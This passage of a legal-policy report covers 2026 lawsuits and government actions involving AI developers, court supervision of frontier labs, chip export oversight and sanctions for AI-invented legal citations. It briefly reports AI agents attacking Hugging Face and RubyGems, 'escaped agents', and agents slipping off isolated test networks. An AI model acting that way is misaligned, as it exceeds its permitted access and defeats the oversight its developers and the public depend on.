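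The state's evidence of danger comes largely from OpenAI and people close to it. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the motion lists an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. It also cites reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026) point out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of those examined so far had caused no known harm outside the companies. Uthmeier also quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Christiano had written that there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

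Uthmeier argues that OpenAI's leaders have in effect endorsed the order by calling for a slowdown. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his office wrote. However, Altman's support for industry-wide rules is not consent to an order against one company. OpenAI replied that it wants policies that apply to every developer, and that it had already paused training of its most capable models. That pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Courts are often reluctant to let a defendant escape an injunction by stopping voluntarily, because the defendant could start again at any time.

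Florida courts have presumed irreparable harm when the government seeks an injunction to protect public health or safety, so Uthmeier may not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. His difficulty is connecting the lawsuit to an order on new models. The complaint concerns how OpenAI marketed and designed a chatbot that Floridians use, and the specific orders it requests deal with children's data and safety claims. An unreleased model in a California test network has not deceived any Florida consumer. OpenAI can also argue that a Florida court has no authority over development work elsewhere that does not arise from its business in the state. The judge could grant the parts of the motion about children and advertising and refuse the part about new models.

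The Highlands County court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December. Uthmeier seems unlikely to drop it. Florida is one of two states to reject an $18 billion child-safety settlement with Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

### The eight states

On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm and violence. They rely mainly on consumer protection law and public nuisance. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska also invoked its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. Kansas's attorney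 general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation.

The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Some also want the company to delete data it took unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) describes another demand, that OpenAI stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

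That demand has the same weakness as Florida's, because a law against misleading consumers is an odd basis for controlling research. Public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community's health or safety, fits better. Courts have sometimes stopped a nuisance before it hurt anyone, but they usually want strong proof that the harm is coming. In August, the state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) had already warned that OpenAI's products "may pose an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm". To stop development, the states would have to produce evidence that this harm is coming.

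No judge appears to have ruled in any of the eight cases. Because the cases were filed separately, OpenAI must defend itself under eight sets of state law, and a loss in one state does not end the other cases. Different judges could also give the company conflicting orders about the same model.

### The suit over the slowdown

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them on September 18, 2026, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which makes a subscription worth less, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Most of the alleged coordination took place on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown.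 The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

These subscribers should find it easier to establish standing than the Denver nurse would, because overpaying by a few dollars a month is a concrete injury and a remote chance of dying in a catastrophe may not be.

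The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds automatically, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others in stages, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same thing.

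Safety may not justify an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price because they believed that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right. It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry cannot defend itself by arguing that competition is harmful. Agreements about the pace of innovation can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and they settled the case.

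The subscribers may have more trouble proving an agreement. Competitors can read the same essay, praise it and act alike without making a deal, so a complaint needs further facts that suggest they made one. Lau and colleagues report that Altman matched Amodei's commitment to give outside evaluators access inside the company, but that Musk and Hassabis announced no similar commitments. The plaintiffs will probably rely on Altman's public agreement and on a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

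Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) reported that Altman thought OpenAI could begin work without one. Josh Hawley rejected an exemption at his September hearing. He also said no to letting the companies write the regulations and to "them colluding any further", according to MeriTalk.

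Hawley is right to be suspicious of a broad exemption, which could let the richest companies decide together how much to improve their products and how hard it should be for newcomers to catch up. His objection is less convincing against a narrow exemption. Sharing reports of escaped agents or methods for testing models does little harm to competition and is probably lawful already, but company lawyers may still advise against it while a class action is pending. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute, but that would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Only Congress can block those suits, and the Defense Production Act offers a precedent. It gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises.

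### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's case could have changed who controls OpenAI. He helped found it as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit, and Microsoft, a major investor, of helping them. His claims included breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

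Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company in March 2025. She thought the balance of hardships would favour stopping the conversion if OpenAI was bound by a charitable trust, but Musk had not shown that he would probably prove it was. She offered an early trial instead because of the "public interest at stake", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

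After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict on May 18, 2026, and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue over the alleged trust and two years for unjust enrichment. He filed in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. He added the claim against Microsoft in November 2024, so its cut-off date was November 2021. Musk testified that he understood what had happened only in 2023, but the jury decided that the alleged harm came before the cut-off dates.

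The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI broke any promise to put its mission ahead of profit. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. In July, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) covered an appeal in a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose, and those of California and Delaware had already used that power with OpenAI. Before letting its 2025 restructuring go ahead, they negotiated conditions without a trial, including that a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt the release of a model.

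### Could a judge supervise a frontier developer?

A court that ordered safeguards would need a way to check them. Judges have supervised prisons, school districts and large companies for years, often under consent decrees. A consent decree is a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce by punishing violations as contempt. The judge can appoint a monitor to inspect the company and report back.

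Courts have supervised software companies before. The 2002 judgment in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three technical experts who could examine the company's source code. Supervision lasted until 2011, about three and a half years longer than planned, largely because Microsoft was slow to produce usable documentation for its rivals. In 2025 a judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He also set up another technical committee but refused to make Google sell the Chrome browser. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, expected the order to have little effect on Google's dominance. Companies can also resist supervision, as Apple did when it spent much of two years fighting over the fees and access of a monitor whom a judge had appointed after its e-books price-fixing case.

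An injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, because the company can be punished for disobeying it. Some orders a court might consider would meet that standard much more easily than others.

| Possible order | How a monitor could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep test machines off the internet | Inspect the network and its logs | Agents may find a route that nobody knew about |
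| Let an outside evaluator approve each new model | Confirm that approval came first | The order must say who chooses the evaluator and what standard applies |
| Stop prolonging conversations | Test a large sample of chats | A follow-up question may be manipulative or useful |
| Build no self-improving model unless it is aligned with human values | No accepted test exists | Neither the company nor the judge could tell when it had complied |

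A judge can enforce the first order without understanding how a model works, as judges supervise prison hospitals without practising medicine. The last order would force the court to settle a question that researchers have not settled. Monitors would also be hard to find, because few people outside the developers have the skills. But the judge would control their appointment, which avoids a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, which would let very large developers choose their own examiners.

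Courts are also slow. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 for monopolising social networking, and in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency, partly because TikTok and YouTube had changed the market in the meantime. Batt and Dinçer (2025) report in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* that many observers saw a basic mismatch between the speed of antitrust cases and that of product development. A safety order that named particular tests could be obsolete before an appeal was over. An order would last longer if it required the developer to follow a process and let a monitor propose new tests for the judge to approve.

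The states may get more from a settlement than from a trial. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that a consent decree, which is a settlement entered as a court order, can provide broader relief than a judge could have ordered after a trial, as long as it resolves a dispute within the court's jurisdiction and does not conflict with the law behind the lawsuit. OpenAI could therefore settle a consumer protection case by agreeing to get outside approval for its new models, even if consumer protection law would not let a judge impose that requirement.

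## Who checks the executive branch when it acts on AI companies?

When a federal agency restricts an AI company, the company can ask a court to lift the restriction, and Congress can investigate the agency's action or change the law behind it. In 2026 the Trump administration excluded Anthropic from military work and forced two of the company's models offline for nearly three weeks. The administration also approved sales of advanced AI chips to China, despite criticism from both parties. Two courts examined the exclusion in detail. No court appears to have reviewed the order that took the models offline, and oversight of chip sales falls almost entirely to Congress.

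### What judges ask about an agency's decision

Most challenges rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). It lets a court set aside an agency's action that violates a statute or the Constitution, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary and capricious". That last test concerns the agency's reasoning. For example, regulators dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because they thought drivers would detach the belts. In 1983, the Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also fails the test if its explanation contradicts its own evidence or conceals its real motive. But a judge can't overturn a well-reasoned decision just because she disagrees with it.

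For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift power generation away from coal.

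Courts defer more to the executive branch on national security, because officials have intelligence and experience that judges lack. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not second-guess the Navy's refusal to give a worker a security clearance. The case for deference is strongest when officials are predicting a threat, and weaker when the dispute is about the meaning of a statute or the government's motive. Anthropic's lawsuits raised all three issues.

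### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its contractual restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

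On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats were at odds, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

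Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth then made formal designations under two statutes, a defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the government exclude risky suppliers from certain information systems. Challenges under the 2018 act must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. It argued in both that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily, denied it a fair process and punished it for its speech.

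| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create a risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon properly rule out milder measures? | No | Yes |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it needed notice beforehand | Yes, notice afterwards was enough |
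| Was this retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert attacks, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.

The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Its lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin found no basis for suspecting this, and noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

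The timing also suggested that the security rationale was a pretext. Michael wrote his memo on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

As a safeguard, § 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed none, and Congress did not ask for more. The government called the omission a harmless error, but Lin counted it among her reasons for finding the designation unlawful. Anthropic could therefore enforce in court a reporting duty that Congress had not enforced itself.

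Lin granted a permanent injunction. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. But Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the Pentagon can still stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit had already signalled more deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. In September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

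The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. He held that this training counts as manipulation even if the motive is good, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He also accepted that Hegseth could end all use of Claude instead of reviewing its uses one system at a time.

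Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious tampering listed before it. The majority has a good textual argument, because "any person" is broader than "adversary" and the list also includes extracting data, which need not be malicious. But the majority's reading covers much ordinary business. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay and so could "deny" the government access to a product.

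The courts' readings of the two statutes are compatible because the statutes use different words, but the courts disagree about motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that finding, as does the Pentagon's tolerance of Anthropic's public advocacy over several years. Lin's best evidence is Michael's memo, which gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government may refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, but it may not punish the company for talking to reporters, and the memo mixed the two reasons.

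Katsas's finding of urgency is also open to question. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court relied on the outbreak of war with Iran within days of the dispute. But the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and was still negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, so it could probably have given the company a few days' notice.

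An article in Just Security suggests distinguishing the government's operational judgments from its legal sanctions. Judges would defer heavily to a decision about which tools military systems use, but would look harder at measures that press other companies to avoid a supplier. The distinction is sensible, but the designation under the 2018 act fits both categories because it removes Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

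That designation remains in force despite Anthropic's win in California. On October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Appeals courts seldom grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflicting California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

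Congress, unlike either court, could decide whether AI should select targets or analyse Americans' data in bulk. It has begun to address target selection. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. Lau and colleagues report that the bill would have the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons to preserve human command responsibility for AI-driven force. Congress could also limit the 2018 act to adversaries.

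### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, and lifted them around the start of July. Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, took part in the talks with Anthropic about restoring access.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority for export controls, lets the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The act also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so export controls can restrict business at home.

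The act probably does not cover ordinary use of a chatbot. When someone in Paris types a question, an answer crosses the border but the model can stay on an American server. In past advisory opinions, Commerce told cloud companies that letting foreigners run software on American servers did not in itself export the software. The department would have a much stronger case for controlling the model's weights, because a company that sends them abroad exports the model itself.

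Anthropic would have had trouble getting a judge to consider this argument. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the APA's provisions on judicial review, so the company could not have challenged one as arbitrary and capricious. It would have had to show that the department had violated the Constitution or flagrantly exceeded its powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court called the second kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning that it rarely succeeds.

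A First Amendment claim might have been more promising. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The ruling lost its force when the court agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Anthropic could have cited the panel's reasoning, but it fits model weights poorly because people don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. The company would have done better to rely on users' right to receive the model's answers.

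Suing also takes time. Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction within weeks in the Pentagon case, but the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide. A company that expects to get its models back through negotiation has little reason to sue, especially when it needs the department's goodwill. As a result, no judge appears to have ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

Congress could not have acted much faster. Senators can write to ask for an order's legal basis, but a letter does not suspend the order. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel agency rules by simple majority, but the act doesn't cover a rule aimed at one named company, and the president can veto the cancellation.

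The FRONTIER Act's time limits and court review would give developers more protection against an order to suspend a model, but they would apply only to orders based on an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could try to avoid them by giving another reason, such as keeping the model's weights out of China.

### Chip exports to China

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which developers use to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records on November 19, 2026. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies.

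Nothing had been delivered by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. The records therefore show only what Commerce was willing to allow. They are still useful to Congress, which otherwise sees little of how the department uses its discretion. Export law keeps licence applications confidential but requires the department to give them to the responsible committee if the chair or the ranking member asks, so the minority party can get them without the majority's help.

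Courts can do very little about a chip export licence that the government should have refused. The company that received it has no reason to sue. Someone who fears that the Chinese military will use the chips would probably lack standing, because the injury depends on a long chain of uncertain events. Judicial review therefore mainly helps companies that the government has restricted.

Congress and the courts can both check the executive branch when it acts on AI companies. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Some members of Congress questioned whether the arrangement was legal, since the Constitution bars taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars fees for export licence applications. Congress can investigate such arrangements, restrict them by law or withhold funding,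 while courts can block unlawful executive action if someone with standing sues.

Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, was smuggling chips. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, they stopped when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

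House members questioned Huang on December 1, and the Senate Banking Committee scheduled a hearing with him for December 3. Huang can explain what Nvidia knew about its customers, but to learn why Commerce approved particular buyers or gave up the Megaspeed case, committees would need testimony from Lutnick and his staff. Those officials can resist by claiming that their internal discussions are privileged. A private company generally can't make that claim, so Congress may learn more about Nvidia's conduct than about the government's.

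A recent executive order requires federal contractors to report congressional requests to the White House, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The administration may therefore learn early what Congress is asking. Companies can still answer the requests, but a contractor that depends on the administration's business may be more cautious if it knows the White House is aware of them.

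On November 16, the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries. A week later it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The first measure came before Mast released his records, and newspapers had been reporting on the chip sales since late October, so it is hard to say how much credit Congress deserves.

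Members of both parties want to put chip restrictions in the defence bill for fiscal 2027. At the start of December they were circulating revised text from four bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions, but Congress had not settled the final text.

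Mast's original version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have had Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales. That review is a weak check because, since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can block an arms sale only by passing a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never stopped a sale this way. Under a permanent ban, a president who wanted to allow chip sales would need Congress to change the law. Trump could avoid the ban by vetoing the whole defence bill, but that would hold up military funding and pay policy over chip sales to China.

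### Could an agency license frontier models under existing law?

If a future administration wanted to require every developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, it would need either a new law from Congress or authority under an existing statute, and no existing statute is a good fit.

The FTC might use the Federal Trade Commission Act to require approved safety tests, issuing a rule that treats releasing a model without one as "unfair" to consumers. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether "unfair" covers such a release. The major questions doctrine would probably defeat the rule anyway, because the power to decide which frontier models may exist has enormous economic and political importance and the act does not mention that power.

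The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and collect information about industries that matter to defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs and safety test results, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act is a much better legal basis for requiring developers to report than for requiring them to get permission. Hegseth threatened to use it to force Anthropic to supply a model, which is almost the opposite of licensing.

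The Export Control Reform Act is the strongest candidate because Congress expressly allowed licensing in it. Commerce could require a licence to send a model's weights abroad. It could try to apply the same rule to a developer that publishes weights online, where foreigners can download them. A developer that kept its weights on American servers and served only American customers would be much harder to reach. The act would therefore suit open-weight models better than most of the leading American ones.

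A developer could also point out that Congress has considered licensing since Altman proposed it in 2023 and has not enacted it. In *West Virginia*, the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency partly because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. Courts are usually wary of reading much into failed bills, but this history would make it harder to argue that Congress had already clearly authorised licensing.

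The government's best response would be to present licensing as a national security measure. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. But in February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that an emergency powers law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs, even though he had declared emergencies involving foreign countries. A judge might therefore accept the government's assessment that a model is dangerous and still hold that the statute does not authorize the government to license it.

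If a licensing scheme survived that challenge and the APA applied, the agency would also have to justify each refusal by explaining what its tests found, how reliable they were and why a milder condition would not work. Simply citing a fear of catastrophe would not be enough. Courts can uphold decisions made under scientific uncertainty if the agency is candid about what it doesn't know. But if the agency approved one company's model and rejected another's with the same test results, the second company would have a strong case.

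An agency can avoid these difficulties by asking for cooperation, as Trump did in his June 2026 order on access to new models. If officials privately asked a developer to delay a model and the developer agreed, there would probably be no order for a court to review. A developer that felt coerced could sue, but it would have to prove that the request was a threat.

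## How do courts treat AI used by lawyers, judges and employers?

Courts also deal with AI in cases that don't involve AI developers. Lawyers and judges' staff use chatbots for research and drafting, parties want to offer AI output as evidence, and employers use software to screen job applicants.

### Invented citations

Chatbots can invent court decisions that look real, but Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the person who signs a court filing responsible for it. The signer, whether a lawyer or someone representing themselves, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that existing law supports the arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. A judge may punish a violation, but only as much as needed to deter another.

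The best-known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, which he blamed on a serving cart. One of his lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, and their brief cited decisions that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them, and when the court asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed fake opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (S.D.N.Y. 2023), Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Two lawyers had submitted fake opinions generated by ChatGPT. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client, Mata, and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT* notes that he would not have punished them if they had admitted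 the mistake immediately.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The total in April was 1,352. The database generally includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the true number of fake citations is higher.

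Charlotin nevertheless says that cases have decreased in 2026, and credits greater awareness and better models, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. That is hard to reconcile with more than 800 additions to the database in about six months. This may be because courts often rule months after a filing, so a recent improvement would take time to appear.

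One of the heaviest sanctions came in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did a proposed brief he submitted afterwards. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Failla entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

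A default judgment punishes a client severely for its lawyer's conduct. Other courts have been much milder. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in February for failing to check an AI-assisted brief and not being candid about it. In October a Brooklyn judge found that a lawyer had violated Rule 11 by citing an invented case, but imposed no sanction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026). The lawyer had withdrawn the citation when confronted, and another judge had already warned him. In these cases, the penalty depended more on what the lawyer did after the first mistake than on the use of AI.

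From January 1, 2027, anyone who signs a document filed in the Tenth Circuit, an appeals court in Denver, will certify that a human has independently checked that each cited authority exists and supports the argument, and that the quotations are accurate. If the signer breaks this rule, the court can disregard the affected argument or dismiss the appeal. The original proposal covered only documents prepared with generative AI, but the final rule covers all documents, according to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026). Judges therefore won't have to decide whether a grammar checker counts as AI.

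The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) warned that disregarding an argument could cause a client to lose a good case, and urged leniency towards people who promptly correct an isolated mistake.

A national rule looks less likely. Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, suggested adding a generative AI certification to Rule 11, partly so that individual judges would stop issuing their own orders (Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion*). Papers prepared for the rules committee's October meeting recommended against this because judges already have the tools they need. The sanctions in *Mata* and *Flycatcher* support that view, though her concern about inconsistent local orders remains.

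### When judges use AI

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. A decision by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a securities case included quotations that did not exist. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026).

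Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on October 6, 2025. Congress funds the courts and can change their procedures, so a committee has a legitimate reason to ask how judges work. However, Congress cannot overturn a judgment in a particular case, and it can remove a federal judge only by impeachment.

Both judges answered within about two weeks. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*). Both said the drafts had skipped their usual review, which they had since tightened (Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025)). Neals also banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI (Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen.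 Grassley Demands Oversight*).

Grassley therefore got a fuller account from two judges than Hawley publicly got from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. His inquiry did less to correct the errors, because the judges had already withdrawn the rulings. The federal courts' administrative office had also issued interim guidance in July, urging judges to verify any use of AI and disclose it where appropriate. The office told Grassley that judges are accountable for all work they do with AI, but the courts declined to share the guidance itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Outsiders therefore could not judge how strict it was.

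Wingate faced a more serious consequence on October 22, 2026, when the Fifth Circuit overturned his later injunction against the Mississippi law and gave the case to a different judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that Wingate had called the errors in his first order "clerical" and said they did not affect his legal reasoning. The appeals court was not persuaded and found that an objective observer might question whether the proceedings were impartial.

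### AI output as evidence

Expert testimony in federal court must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert has to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, and that it rests on sufficient facts and a reliable application of a reliable method. The other side can then cross-examine the expert.

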